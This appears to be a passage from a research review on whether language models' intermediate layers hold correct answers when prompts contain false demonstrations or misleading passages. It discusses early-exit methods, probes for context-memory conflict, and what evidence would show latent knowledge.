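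The zero-shot baseline is also needed to distinguish between the two explanations. If discarding false context does as well as stopping early, a prior is enough to explain the earlier layer's accuracy. Wynn and colleagues present discarding the context and stopping early as alternative remedies and write that either is better than using the final output.

Stopping early can reduce accuracy when the context is helpful. On some tasks, certain thresholds kept at least 95% of the gain from correct demonstrations and still beat the full model with incorrect ones. On others, Wynn and colleagues found a direct trade-off between the two. The guarantee covers only the average over both kinds of prompt. Suppose half the prompts have correct demonstrations, which remove 20 errors per 100 questions, and the other half have incorrect ones, which add 25. The average is 2.5 extra errors per 100, within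 a limit of 5, but people whose prompts contain incorrect demonstrations get much worse answers.

A stricter version of the method counts every negative loss as zero, so gains from good context can't offset losses from bad context. It protects better against false demonstrations but loses more of the benefit of correct ones. The guarantee still doesn't cover false demonstrations on their own.

Wynn and colleagues had to bar exits from the first half of the network (before layer 16 in a 32-layer model) because those layers were often confident in wrong answers, across all four models and all eight datasets. A confident early readout is therefore poor evidence of knowledge, and any advantage over the final output is limited to a range of later layers. Part of the early overconfidence could arise because the unembedding doesn't fit the vectors from those layers, but the versions trained for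 early exit were overconfident too.

They also tested T5-Large, an older model, on questions about short passages. Some passages contained the answer and others only a plausible wrong one. The method discarded 0.9% of the helpful passages and only 3.0% of the misleading ones, so the model's confidence was rarely enough to detect a misleading passage. When the method did discard a misleading passage, the zero-shot answer did better on 71% of questions. The dataset has no correct answers for the misleading cases, so GPT-5 supplied them, and any mistakes it made would affect the scores.

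### Where context and memory come into conflict

To recognise that a passage is false, a model needs at least some internal sign that the passage conflicts with what the model learned in training. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) used probes to look for this sign in Llama3-8B. The probes found no sign of conflict in the early layers. The signal peaked at layers 13 and 14, and the probes became better at predicting whether the model would answer from memory or from the context up to layer 16.

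A right answer from one of this model's early layers is therefore unlikely to reflect a judgement that the context is false. An answer at layer 16 could, because information about the conflict is available by then. True and false demonstrations separate at roughly the same depth in Llama-2-7B (layers 13 to 17), and answers to factual questions become readable there in Llama-3.1-8B (layer 15). If the three results describe the same process, models detect the conflict at about the layer where they form an answer. They would then be unlikely to hold a finished answer for many layers without any influence from the context.

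A conflict signal also doesn't show whether the model or the passage is wrong. If the model's stored answer for Australia's capital is "Sydney" and the passage gives "Canberra", the two disagree just as much as when the model is right and the passage is wrong.

The same limit applies to a result from Liu and colleagues. They combined two internal measures, averaged over layers. One compares the output with the parts of the document the model attended to, and the other tracks how much the MLPs changed the prediction. Across four models, the combined score was higher for a true document than for its falsified version on an average of 79% of questions. When the models were asked directly for their confidence, their answers were higher for the true document only about 20% of the time, perhaps partly because a tie counts as a failure.

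The models' internal processing therefore differs between the two documents. But the true document usually agrees with what the models learned in training, so the score may only measure that agreement. Repeating the test on questions the models get wrong without a document would help show whether it does.

### What knowledge would require

One correct readout is weak evidence that a model knows something. The evidence would be stronger if the answer stayed the same when the question was reworded, if the model used it in other inferences, and if it affected what the model does.

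The evidence on rewording is mixed. The early peak in Halawi and colleagues' film-review experiment appeared in ten of 15 prompt formats and depended on the label words. These results show whether the average advantage persists when the format changes, but not whether the model gives the same answer about the same review. A proper test would put each question in several wordings, keep the false context, and count how often one layer's answer stays the same. Even perfect consistency wouldn't distinguish latent knowledge from an answer that ignores the context, because a prior or a misconception can also be stable.

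Latent knowledge would be easier to distinguish from a simple association if the model used the fact in other inferences. Suppose the context says that Sydney is Australia's capital, and the question is which city a new ambassador should move to. If an earlier layer favours "Canberra", the model has applied the fact to a question that doesn't ask for it directly. Halawi and colleagues' prompts only require a label, so they can't test this. The dummy labels in Wynn and colleagues' study come closer, because the model has to recognise a topic and then apply a stated rule. Ni and Zou's hidden intermediate facts, such as "Spain" in a question about Madrid, are also relevant, but they rarely ranked near the top.

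To show that the earlier answer affects behaviour, an experimenter has to change it and see whether the output changes with it. Removing false induction heads doesn't test this, because it blocks the source of the false labels without changing the earlier answer. In Rana's study of ordinary factual questions, shifting the vector towards the right answer almost never worked before the answer became readable, but usually worked near the final layer. In Ni and Zou's study, strengthening the intermediate facts had a specific effect in only two of the four models.

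A model can also have relevant information and fail to use it. Liu and colleagues prompted Llama-3-8B for its confidence before it answered. Its stated confidence was higher with a helpful document than with an irrelevant one on 94% of questions, but the irrelevant documents lowered its accuracy from 71% to 58%.
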